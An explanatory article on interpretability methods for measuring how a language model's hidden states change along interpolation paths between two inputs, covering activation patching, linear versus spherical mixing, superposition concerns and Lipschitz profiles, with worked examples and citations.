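# Measuring how smoothly a language model's hidden state changes between two inputs

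## What is measured when a model's hidden state is followed from one input to another?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which differ from one text to another. Researchers can build a series of intermediate inputs between two inputs, record these numbers for each input, and check whether they change by even amounts or stay nearly constant and then jump. The method belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from the computations inside them.

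### From text to hidden states

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and assigns each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Where the cuts fall depends on the model. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* that the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 turns "10" into one token, number 605, while those of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen turn it into two.

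The model then replaces each token number with an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is easy to inspect, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each an embedding of 1,024 numbers. It has 24 layers (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*). Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately.

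Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the result is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In two dimensions, if the embedding is (1, 2) and the first layer outputs (0.5, −1), the residual stream is then (1.5, 1). A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token position after a given layer. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 240 hidden states of 1,024 numbers each. The model uses the hidden state at the last position after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

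Comparing whole inputs usually requires a single vector for each input, called a pooled state. Researchers commonly use either the last token's hidden state or the mean of all the tokens' hidden states. If a two-token text has hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 1), the last-token state is (3, 1) and the mean is (2, 2).

The distance between two hidden states is usually measured as L2 distance or cosine distance. L2 distance, also called Euclidean distance, is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated by squaring the differences between their coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L2 distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 5. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on their directions, not their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart by L2 distance but 0 apart by cosine distance, because they point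 the same way. For vectors of length one the choice hardly matters, since, as lecture slides from Stanford University show, the squared L2 distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ, which is twice the cosine distance. Hidden states vary in length, so the two distances can rank pairs of states differently.

### The measurement in five steps

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) provides two inputs that can illustrate the experiment. Input A is "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the top next-word prediction of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, is "quiet". Input B ends in "in" instead of "very", and the top prediction is "a".

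1. Run the model on A and on B, and save the hidden state at the last token position after the first layer. Call these two vectors $a$ and $b$.
2. Choose interpolation coefficients $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, rising from $\alpha_0 = 0$ to $\alpha_N = 1$. Janiak and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced values, so $N = 49$.
3. For each coefficient, mix the two saved vectors: $x_k = a + \alpha_k (b - a)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixture lies halfway between "very" and "in", a place that no actual word occupies.
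4. Run the model on A again, but replace the last token's hidden state after the first layer with $x_k$ and let the later layers continue. The name for this replacement is activation patching. Record the hidden state that comes out of a later layer, here the last one, and call it $h_k$.
5. Measure how the series $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_N$ moves.

The sentences differ only in their last word so that swapping one vector turns the run on A completely into the run on B. In models of this type, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so everything before the last position is identical in the two runs. After the swap, $h_N$ is therefore exactly the hidden state that B would have produced by itself. With two unrelated sentences, the same swap would leave A's earlier words in place, and the path would end at a hybrid of the two runs.

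The input path is the series of intermediate inputs, which can be mixed vectors or real texts. In a text sweep, each input is a real text with one element changed. For example, the number in "Approximately 9 cases were observed" might increase by one at each step. This method doesn't require patching the model. The hidden states $h_0$ to $h_N$ form the trajectory.

Step 5 can take several forms. The step distance is the distance between neighbours, $\lVert h_k - h_{k-1} \rVert$ if one uses L2. Dividing it by the size of the input step and plotting the result against α gives a Lipschitz profile. The drift is the distance from the start, $\lVert h_k - h_0 \rVert$. Dividing the drift by its value at the far end gives the relative distance, which starts at 0 and finishes at 1. Researchers also draw the trajectory in two or three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds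 the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. The resulting curve is a PCA arc. "Lipschitz profile", "drift" and "PCA arc" are descriptive labels rather than standard terms, and papers report the same quantities under names such as step size, maximum slope or relative distance.

Suppose $N = 4$ and the drift is 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The hidden state has moved away from the start at a constant rate. If the drift is instead 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, the endpoints are just as far apart, but most of the increase falls between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, where the step distance must be at least 7.

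### Three things called a trajectory

The literature uses "trajectory" for several different series of hidden states, which are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. A hidden state has a layer and a token position, and in an interpolation experiment it also has a value of α. Varying one of these while holding the other two constant produces a path of hidden states.

Following the hidden state from layer to layer shows how a model transforms a single text into a prediction. Sarfati and colleagues did this with thousands of 50-token chunks, mostly from Thoreau's *Walden*. They found that the paths stay close together, and that about 256 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions at each layer are enough to recover most of the final prediction. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured how long such paths are and how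 sharply they turn. Paths for reasoning and analogy prompts turned by 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer on average, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that varied only the wording.

Comparing hidden states at successive token positions shows how the state changes as the model reads or writes a text. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded a state after each added step of an argument and found that the states move in similar ways for arguments with the same logical form, even when topic and language differ. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) measured the average L2 distance between the final-layer states of consecutive generated tokens and found that larger distances went with less fluent text.

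Four papers from 2026 extend this work on tokens. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* compares how much the path across tokens bends at the first layer and at later ones. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* relates the word-by-word path to the effort people spend on each word, and finds the dominant effect with a window of three words. *Geometry of Divergence* treats each conversation turn as one step and measures the angle between the displacements of successive turns. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* uses paths across both tokens and layers. For the path across layers, it divides the distance travelled by the straight-line distance between the path's ends.

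Varying α while holding the layer and position constant gives the trajectory along an input path, the only one of the three trajectories that bears on how smoothly a model responds to a change of input. The sum $\sum_i \lVert h_{i+1} - h_i \rVert$ can be computed across layers, across tokens or along an input path, but it measures something different in each case. At a single token position, the step between layers is what a layer added to the residual stream. The step from one token to the next reflects the new text. In both cases the model or the text sets the spacing; GPT-2 medium, for example, has no layer between 12 and 13. Zhou and colleagues posit a smooth curve through their recorded points, but as a hypothesis about what lies between them. With mixed vectors, the experimenter sets the spacing and can always add a point between two neighbours to examine an apparent jump. A text sweep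 offers less freedom, since there is no whole number between 9 and 10 to add.

### Why anyone measures it

The most immediate reason to measure smoothness is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states as it runs in order to change its behaviour. Steering also requires choosing a strength, the factor that scales the vector. Raising the strength slightly adds a small effect if hidden states respond evenly, but if they respond in jumps, a low strength does almost nothing and a slightly higher one changes the behaviour outright.

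In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) traced how a model's layers deform curves through the space of hidden states. They describe that space as packed with basins, regions into which the layers funnel nearby states. In Llama 3 8B Instruct they found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Pushing the hidden state at a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. In a second experiment they steered a model from English into Chinese, choosing the strength each time so that the state landed inside the target basin. The output contained 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength.

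Robustness testing relies on a similar assumption, though testers seldom state it. A tester who changes an input slightly, sees the same answer and calls the model stable is generalising from a few points to everything near them. Janiak and colleagues describe regions in which small changes to a hidden state barely affect the output, with edges where equally small changes affect it a great deal. If that is right, a pass is as much evidence about the tested input's distance from an edge as about the model.

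A monitor that raises an alarm when a hidden state moves unusually far is useful only if its users know how far hidden states move when nothing is wrong, and whether an ordinary change of input can also produce a large movement. Zhang and colleagues have already used the size of the hidden state's steps between tokens to adjust a model's sampling settings as it generated text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a second model, was 14.6 with this method and 48.5 with fixed settings.

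### Two expectations

One might expect the hidden state to change gradually between two inputs, so that the halfway input yields something like a halfway state. A transformer consists of multiplications, additions and smooth functions, so a small enough change in the input vectors can only produce a small change in the output. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. As the mixture moved from apples to bananas, the model's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no".

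The alternative expectation is that the hidden state changes in categorical jumps. It would hardly change over long stretches of the path (plateaus), and most of the change would happen in a short stretch between them (a boundary). Text gives some reason to expect this, since sentences ending in "was very" and "was in" need different kinds of continuation, and a mixture of the two grammars would not be useful. Human speech perception offers a precedent. When experimenters vary a speech sound in equal steps, listeners hear one consonant and then another, and they distinguish two sounds more easily across the dividing line than on the same side of it. Psychologists call this categorical perception, and Cacioli tested for a counterpart in language models by stepping through the whole numbers.

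That test expresses the two expectations as distances between numbers. If a model places numbers on a smoothly compressed scale, the distance between two of them should follow the difference of their logarithms, so the steps should shrink steadily, from 0.118 between 8 and 9 to 0.105 between 9 and 10. The categorical version adds a fixed amount, set at 1, whenever two numbers have different digit counts. This leaves the step from 8 to 9 at 0.118 but raises the step from 9 to 10 to 1.105.

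## How is the path between two inputs built, and which state is read?

Before running the model, the experimenter has to choose a path between the two inputs and which hidden state to record. Both choices affect the result. For example, the hidden state's changes can look smooth along one path but include a jump along another with the same endpoints.

### Three ways to build the path

The earliest place to mix two inputs is the embedding, before any layer has run. The experimenter pairs the tokens of the two texts position by position and computes, for each position $i$,

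$$e_i(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_i^A + \alpha\,e_i^B .$$

The whole model then runs on the mixed embeddings. The number and order of tokens stay fixed, as does the embedding at every position where the two texts have the same token. The two texts must have the same number of tokens so that each embedding has a partner. The method also works best when partners play the same role in their sentences. If text B has an extra word near the start, the formula pairs every later token with the wrong partner. The intermediate inputs could never occur in ordinary use. For example, Marro and colleagues report that their mixture of "apples" and "bananas" matches no known token.

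Texts often differ in length for trivial reasons, such as an amount of money that takes two tokens in one prompt and three in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles this by treating the fixed parts of a prompt template as anchors and matching the positions between two anchors proportionally. If a field runs from position 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 10 to 18 in the other, position 12 in the first corresponds to position 14 in the second. The paper uses this to patch states from one prompt into another, but the same matching would also pair embeddings approximately. Marro and colleagues varied length gradually by giving each token a "duration", a factor that multiplies its weight in attention and normally equals 1. A token of duration 0 would contribute nothing to the others, so shrinking durations gives a gradual path between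 texts of unequal length.

The second method is the activation patching described earlier, which can start from any layer. A patch at the last position leaves every earlier position fixed. The two texts don't strictly need equal token counts, because each supplies only one vector. In their largest experiment, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books. A relative distance of 1 in that experiment means reaching a hybrid, with text B's vector at the last position and text A's earlier positions, rather than text B itself. As before, no text is known to produce the vectors between the two ends.

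The choice of layers also matters because only the layers after the patch can bend the path. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) patched at layer 2 and recorded at the second-to-last layer to leave as many layers as possible in between. They avoided the last layer because it behaves atypically.

A text sweep changes one element of the input in steps and keeps the wording around it fixed. Every intermediate input is a text that could occur, although some may be much rarer than others. The element must have a natural order, as a number, a date or an age does; no agreed series of words leads from "very" to "in". The token count may change partway through the sweep, which can by itself cause a jump in the hidden state.

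### Straight lines, arcs and the norm dip

For mixed vectors, the experimenter still has to choose the line along which to mix. Linear interpolation, the rule used so far, follows the straight line $x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b$ between vectors $a$ and $b$. Spherical interpolation follows an arc. Let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the same vectors scaled to length one, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

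$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat a + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat b$$

has length one for every $\alpha$ and turns from $a$ to $b$ at a constant rate. The experimenter multiplies it by the length the vectors should have. If $a$ and $b$ differ in length, one option is to let the length move linearly from the first to the second. The formula becomes unstable when the vectors are nearly parallel, because $\sin\theta$ is then close to zero. In that case Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, switch to a straight line rescaled to length one, which is almost identical at such small angles.

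The two methods differ most in the middle. A vector's length is also called its norm, and linear mixing shortens it. For two vectors of equal length $r$, the midpoint satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{r^2 + r^2 + 2r^2\cos\theta}{4} = r^2\cos^2\frac{\theta}{2},$$

so its length is $r\cos(\theta/2)$. That is 0.97 of the original length at 30 degrees, 0.71 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 120 degrees. Spherical mixing has no such dip.

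Janiak and colleagues mixed states linearly. They argued that normalisation layers keep hidden states close to a sphere, and that most linear mixtures also stay close to it because the space has so many dimensions. The formula does not support the second claim, because the midpoint's length depends on the angle between the two states and not on the number of dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular, and at 90 degrees the midpoint is 29% shorter than the original states. The claim does hold for states that point in similar directions, as those of two nearly identical sentences may. Computing the angle for each pair is an easy way to check this.

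Heimersheim, a co-author of that paper, used a path of constant length in the 2026 study. He and Ferreira da Silva turned a state $a$ by an angle $\varphi$ towards a chosen direction $d$:

$$a(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; a + \sin\varphi\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. They wanted to separate the effect of direction from the effect of length. When they repeated the experiment by simply adding a vector, their main result held, so at least that result does not depend on the choice.

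In general, though, a dip matters because of the normalisation layers. Before attention and before the MLP, a typical transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that tells how each output number responds to each input number:

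$$J = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^{T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $I$ the identity matrix. The bracket removes any change along $x$ itself, since normalisation discards length. The fraction in front magnifies the rest, and it grows as $x$ gets shorter. At a midpoint of half the usual length, a sideways change of a given size therefore has twice its usual effect on what the next attention or MLP block receives.

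The consequence for a whole path follows from the geometry. If $a$ and $b$ have equal length, the direction of the linear mixture turns at a rate of

$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\alpha} = \frac{\sin\theta}{1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\theta)}$$

radians per unit of $\alpha$. The rate at the midpoint is $1/\cos^2(\theta/2)$ times the rate at the ends, which is twice as fast at 90 degrees and four times as fast at 120. After normalisation, evenly spaced linear mixtures are no longer evenly spaced, and the largest steps fall in the middle of the path, before the model has learned to do anything with them. The residual stream adds a second effect, since the same layer output turns a short vector further than a long one.

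Rescaling the linear mixtures to length $r$ removes the dip in length but leaves the points unevenly spaced. For two fixed vectors, the rescaled line is the same arc that spherical interpolation follows, since both stay in the plane of $a$ and $b$, although Nigam and colleagues describe it as a different curve. The two methods differ only in where they place the points along the arc. When $a$ and $b$ are 90 degrees apart and $\alpha = 0.25$, the rescaled mixture has turned by 18.4 degrees and the spherical one by 22.5.

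Diffusion language models, which start from a row of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps, provide some evidence that the choice between linear and spherical mixing affects a model. Some of these models replace a mask's embedding with a mixture of the mask and the tokens the model currently favours. Nigam and colleagues measured an average angle of about 73 degrees between the two, at which a halfway linear mixture of equal-length vectors keeps 80% of their length. With spherical mixing, a 169-million-parameter model scored 28 to 56% higher than with linear mixing on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. They also changed how the favoured tokens were averaged, so the gain may not come from spherical mixing alone. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving both kinds of mixture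 the same length. Spherical mixing was still more accurate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The two mixtures then differ only in how far they have turned at a given mixing weight, which matters to a model that uses one weight at a time. On an input path that runs from 0 to 1, this difference changes where along the $\alpha$ axis a jump appears and how steep it looks, but not which states the path passes through.

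### Could the model ever produce these mixtures?

Fixing the length does not make a mixture natural. Many researchers think that models rely on superposition, which means they represent far more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few features are active at once, so most of the space stays empty.

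In a three-dimensional space with eight features, of which exactly two are active in any state, every state lies on one of 28 planes, one for each pair of features. A straight line from a point on one plane to a point on another leaves the first plane immediately, and nearly every point in between is a state the model never produces. Larger models have the same problem. If $a$ combines 100 active features and $b$ combines 100 others, their midpoint has 200 features at half strength. A path along a single feature's direction avoids this problem because it changes only how active that feature is. If superposition is right, experiments with mixed vectors mostly measure how a model handles states outside its normal range.

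Other ways of editing hidden states have the same problem as interpolation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural states, which a model produces unaided, with states edited by three techniques: adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding a state from learned features, and swapping a learned component between two states. With all three, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

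Grant and colleagues consider such departures harmless if they don't affect later layers, but a departure can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. To show how, they built a small network with three hidden units, each of which switches on above a threshold. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A, but only because of the third unit, which no natural state of either class activates. An experimenter who checked only the network's output would think the edit had worked in the normal way.

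In the same network, a straight path between two natural class A states can leave class A. The states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both belong to class A, but at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units output exactly 0, as they do for class B. One safeguard that Grant and colleagues discuss is to move an edited state back into the region made up of all weighted averages of natural states. This would leave the midpoint unchanged, because it is already such an average.

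The main reply to the objection that mixed vectors mean nothing to a model is that real models respond to them in an orderly way. Janiak and colleagues found smooth curves or a single jump, rather than the erratic outputs one would expect if the vectors were meaningless. Marro and colleagues found that Llama 3 gives "green" as the most common colour of something between apples and bananas.

Error correction might explain this. When features overlap, each active feature slightly activates others, and in theory a model that computes with such features has to suppress this interference. Layers that do so might also clean up a mixed vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for signs of this by turning early hidden states towards directions that stand for concepts, such as gender or wealth, and towards blends of two concepts. They recorded the angle needed to move a later state by more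 than a set amount. From these angles they calculated an exponent $p$, which equals 2 if only the size of the change matters and exceeds 2 if a blend needs a larger turn than a single direction. In Gemma-2-9B the average was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. The exponent for concept directions also exceeded 2 in five other models.

This is consistent with error correction that leaves real features alone and suppresses blends, but the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, $p = 2.42$ means an even blend has to go only about 6% further than either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their concept directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy model whose features they knew exactly, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4.

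Error correction explains the ends of a path more easily than its middle. A small departure from a natural state is the kind of noise a model would need to remove, but the midpoint is far from both ends. It remains unclear why the later layers so often bring the midpoint close to one of the ends rather than to a third state or noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim allow for other explanations, including a learned robustness unrelated to error correction, and layers that push stray states back onto a lower-dimensional surface where the natural ones lie. Grant and colleagues' small network also shows that an orderly output does not prove the model reached it in the normal way.

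Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far edited states depart from natural ones and repeat the intervention in different contexts. They also propose a training objective, the Counterfactual Latent loss, that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this loss reduced the departure without reducing accuracy. It suits edits learned through training, but it cannot help with a point halfway between "very" and "in", because that point has no natural counterpart to use as a target.

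*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) implements the first recommendation for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The library computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched state, which measures how far the state is from natural states relative to how much those states vary in the same direction. It labels a large departure harmless if the effect on the output is small and pernicious if the effect is large. On an interpolation path, that rule could label plateaus harmless and boundaries pernicious whatever their cause, so the distance is more informative than the label.

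A more thorough remedy is to choose a path that stays among natural states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 states for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To move between two days, they patched in 50 states along this curve and, for comparison, 50 along a straight line. The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, whereas on the straight line probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any single day.

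Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from a second curve, fitted to the model's normal answers. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.93 along the straight path and 0.34 along the curved path. Across four tasks, the curved path did better by an average factor of 2.8. Part of this advantage is built in, since the curved path passes through averages of real states. But the model and endpoints were the same in both cases, so the choice of path alone determined whether the answer jumped.

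*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for numbers, using states that represent normal distributions with means of 300 and 700. A straight path between them gave far too wide a distribution when its mean reached 500, while a path through the states for intermediate means kept the right width. Both studies depend on a concept with known intermediate values, so they combine patching with something like a text sweep. There are no intermediate values between "very" and "in" to fit a curve through.

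### Which hidden state to record

Patching can change hidden states only in layers after the patch, and only at the patched position and later ones. Similarly, when a text sweep varies the number in "Approximately 9 cases were observed", the hidden state at "Approximately" stays the same in every layer. The state at the number reflects the new token directly, while the state at the end of the sentence reflects only what attention has carried forward.

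Taking the mean over all positions dilutes the change. If $\Delta h_i$ is the change at position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens, the mean changes by

$$\Delta \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta h_i .$$

If the hidden states of 20 tokens are averaged and only one of them changes, the mean moves a twentieth as far as that state, so an L2 distance of 10 becomes 0.5. Cosine distance shrinks more, because for small changes it grows with the square of the angle, and a twentieth of the angle gives about a four-hundredth of the distance. If the edit is at position 15, the hidden states at the first 14 positions don't change, and the last six may each change by a different amount.

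If the token count stays the same along the path, rescaling to relative distance cancels the $1/n$ factor from averaging, so a jump at a single position keeps its shape. But if several positions jump at different values of $\alpha$, their mean can change in small steps or look almost smooth. If a text sweep adds a token with state $h_{\text{new}}$ at the end, the mean shifts by $(h_{\text{new}} - \bar h)/(n+1)$ even though no earlier state has changed. The last token's state isn't diluted by averaging, but it covers only one position and mainly serves to predict the next token.

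The hidden state at a single position can also be noisy. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered a prompt's embeddings, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue the prompt with and without the alteration, and tracked the distance between the two runs. The distance between individual tokens' hidden states fluctuated strongly, jumped when the runs first chose different tokens, and often corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. The researchers then split the generated text into sentences and used a separate model to convert each sentence into one vector. With these vectors, the runs separated gradually and with much smaller fluctuations on most of the distance measures, but the fluctuations grew on the measure that compares the two runs' internal similarity patterns.

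These trajectories run across generated tokens, where choosing a different token changes all the text that follows. The text on an input path is fixed, so it doesn't have this source of noise. Also, unlike a plain mean of hidden states, the sentence vectors came from a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

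## What does a Lipschitz profile measure, and what does its peak mean?

A Lipschitz profile gives one slope for each step of a trajectory, calculated by dividing the step distance by the size of the input step. The profile's peak summarizes a whole path in one number, but that number depends heavily on the grid of α values and on what the experimenter divides by. Marro et al. and Janiak et al. both report a maximum slope of some kind.

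### From a constant to a profile

The name comes from a property of functions. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, call a function $f$ Lipschitz continuous if some number $K$ satisfies

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. If it is 3, moving the input by 0.1 can never move the output by more than 0.3. The function tanh has a Lipschitz constant because its slope never exceeds 1. The exponential function has none, since it gets steeper without limit.

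This constant is global, meaning it covers all inputs, so the steepest spot determines it. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) also uses a local Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast the output can change near one input. It is the largest factor by which the Jacobian at that input stretches any vector. For a differentiable function, the global constant is the least upper bound of the local ones.

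A Lipschitz profile applies the same ratio to neighbouring points on one path:

$$L_i = \frac{\lVert h_{i+1}-h_i\rVert}{\lVert x_{i+1}-x_i\rVert}.$$

$x_i$ is the input at $\alpha_i$, and $h_i$ is the hidden state the model produces from it. If the experimenter patches a single vector, $x_i$ is that vector. If they mix the embeddings at several positions, $x_i$ is the mixed embeddings joined into one vector.

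When the patched vector $x$ and the recorded state $h$ belong to the residual stream at the same position, 1 is a natural reference value. In that case $h = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is everything the layers after the patch add. If $g$ stayed constant, $h$ would move exactly as far as $x$, giving a value of 1. A value above 1 means that the layers enlarge the change, while a value below 1 means that they partly cancel it, because $\lVert \Delta x + \Delta g\rVert$ can only be smaller than $\lVert \Delta x\rVert$ if $\Delta g$ points partly against $\Delta x$. A plateau on such a path therefore requires the layers to counteract the change in $x$.

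### Dividing by the change in α

A common variant leaves the input vectors out and divides by the change in the interpolation coefficient:

$$S_i = \frac{\lVert h_{i+1}-h_i\rVert}{\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i}.$$

On a straight line from $a$ to $b$, the input step is $(\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i)\lVert b-a\rVert$, so $S_i = \lVert b-a\rVert\, L_i$. For one pair of inputs, the two profiles have the same shape and differ only in scale. Across pairs, $S_i$ can differ even when the model is equally sensitive, because it also depends on the distance between the inputs. Suppose one pair of vectors lies 5 apart and another 20 apart, and every change in the input produces an equally large change in the hidden state. Then $L_i$ is 1 throughout for both pairs, but $S_i$ is 5 for the first and 20 for the second.

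The $S$ and $L$ profiles also differ in shape when equal steps in α produce unequal steps in the input. This happens with linear mixtures rescaled to constant length, which turn fastest in the middle. A model that passed on every change unaltered would then have a hump in its $S$ profile and an almost flat $L$ profile. If the mixtures are not rescaled, the raw input steps are equal, so dividing by them does not remove the larger steps that normalisation produces in the middle. The experimenter can also plot the angle between neighbouring inputs to separate that effect from the rest.

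In a text sweep, the experimenter has to choose how to measure the change in input, and this choice can create or remove a trend. Suppose the hidden state moves equally far when a number changes from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100. Dividing by the change in the number gives equal slopes, but dividing by the change in its logarithm makes the second slope about ten times the first. The experimenter can also divide by embedding distance if the token count stays the same.

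### Two toy paths

Two invented trajectories show how to read a profile. Both follow a quarter of a circle of radius 1, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, in nine steps. The α values are evenly spaced and the inputs lie 1 apart, so $L_i$ and $S_i$ are equal. The even path turns by 10 degrees at every step. The staircase path turns by 2 degrees at every step except the fifth, where it turns by 74 degrees. A step that turns by $\theta$ has a straight-line length of $2\sin(\theta/2)$, and its slope is nine times that length because each step covers a ninth of the distance between the inputs.

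| | Even path | Staircase path, small steps | Staircase path, middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10° | 2° | 74° |
| Step length | 0.174 | 0.035 | 1.204 |
| Slope per unit of α | 1.57 | 0.31 | 10.8 |

The even path's profile is a horizontal line at 1.57. The staircase's profile has a floor at 0.31 and a single peak at 10.8, which is 34 times its median. The two paths have the same endpoints and similar average slopes, 1.57 and 1.48. On an evenly spaced grid, the average slope is the total length of the steps, so it contains almost no information about evenness.

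The ratio of peak to median separates the two paths, but it depends as much on the median as on the peak. If the small steps were 1 degree each and the middle step 82, the peak would rise by 9%, to 11.8, but the ratio would more than double, from 34 to 75, mainly because the median would halve. A very flat plateau can therefore produce a very large ratio from an ordinary peak, so it helps to report the peak and the median separately.

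The profile also depends on where the grid points fall. If one fell halfway through the 74-degree turn, the profile would contain two neighbouring slopes of 5.7 instead of one of 10.8, even though the model and the path would be the same.

### Why the peak is only a lower bound

Every $L_i$ is the ratio from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, worked out for one pair of inputs. The constant has to be at least as large as the ratio for any pair, so

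$$\max_i L_i \le \mathrm{Lip}(f),$$

where $f$ is the function from the patched vector to the recorded hidden state, with the rest of the text fixed. Marro and colleagues describe their maximum slope, before rescaling, as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Strictly, it estimates the constant of their output score as a function of α along one path, and it can only err downwards.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, use the same kind of estimator on robot-control programs that turn random noise into a movement, and they state that its maximum is a lower bound. They took two noise vectors that led to different valid routes, placed 101 points on the line between them, and found the last point that still gave the first route and the next one that gave the second. They divided the distance between the movements at those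 two points by the distance between the points. The two points were 0.155 apart in a task with two routes and 12.7 apart in a task with sixteen, where about half of the points on the lines gave no valid route. A ratio over such a long gap is an average, and the change may be much steeper somewhere inside the gap.

The Jacobian makes the shortfall precise. Let $u = (b-a)/\lVert b-a\rVert$ be the direction of a straight input path. Adding up the derivatives between two neighbouring grid points gives

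$$L_i = \left\lVert \frac{1}{\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i}\int_{\alpha_i}^{\alpha_{i+1}} J(x(\alpha))\,u \;d\alpha \right\rVert .$$

Each slope $L_i$ is thus the length of the average of $J(x)\,u$ over one step, where $J(x)\,u$ is the Jacobian applied to the path's direction. As the steps shrink, $L_i$ approaches $\lVert J(x)\,u\rVert$. Wider steps average out steep spots shorter than a step, and movements in opposite directions within a step cancel.

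Even an exact value of $\lVert J(x)\,u\rVert$ gives the stretch in only one direction, whereas the local Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch in any direction. Suppose a two-dimensional Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The local constant is 10, but a path along the second coordinate has a slope of only 0.1. The gap is likely to be large in the spaces that language models use. If the Jacobian of a state with 1,024 dimensions stretches a single direction by 100 and leaves all the orthogonal directions unchanged, the root mean square of the stretch over random directions is only 3.3. The direction from one text's hidden state to another's is not random, so it may align with the most-stretched directions better or worse than a random direction would.

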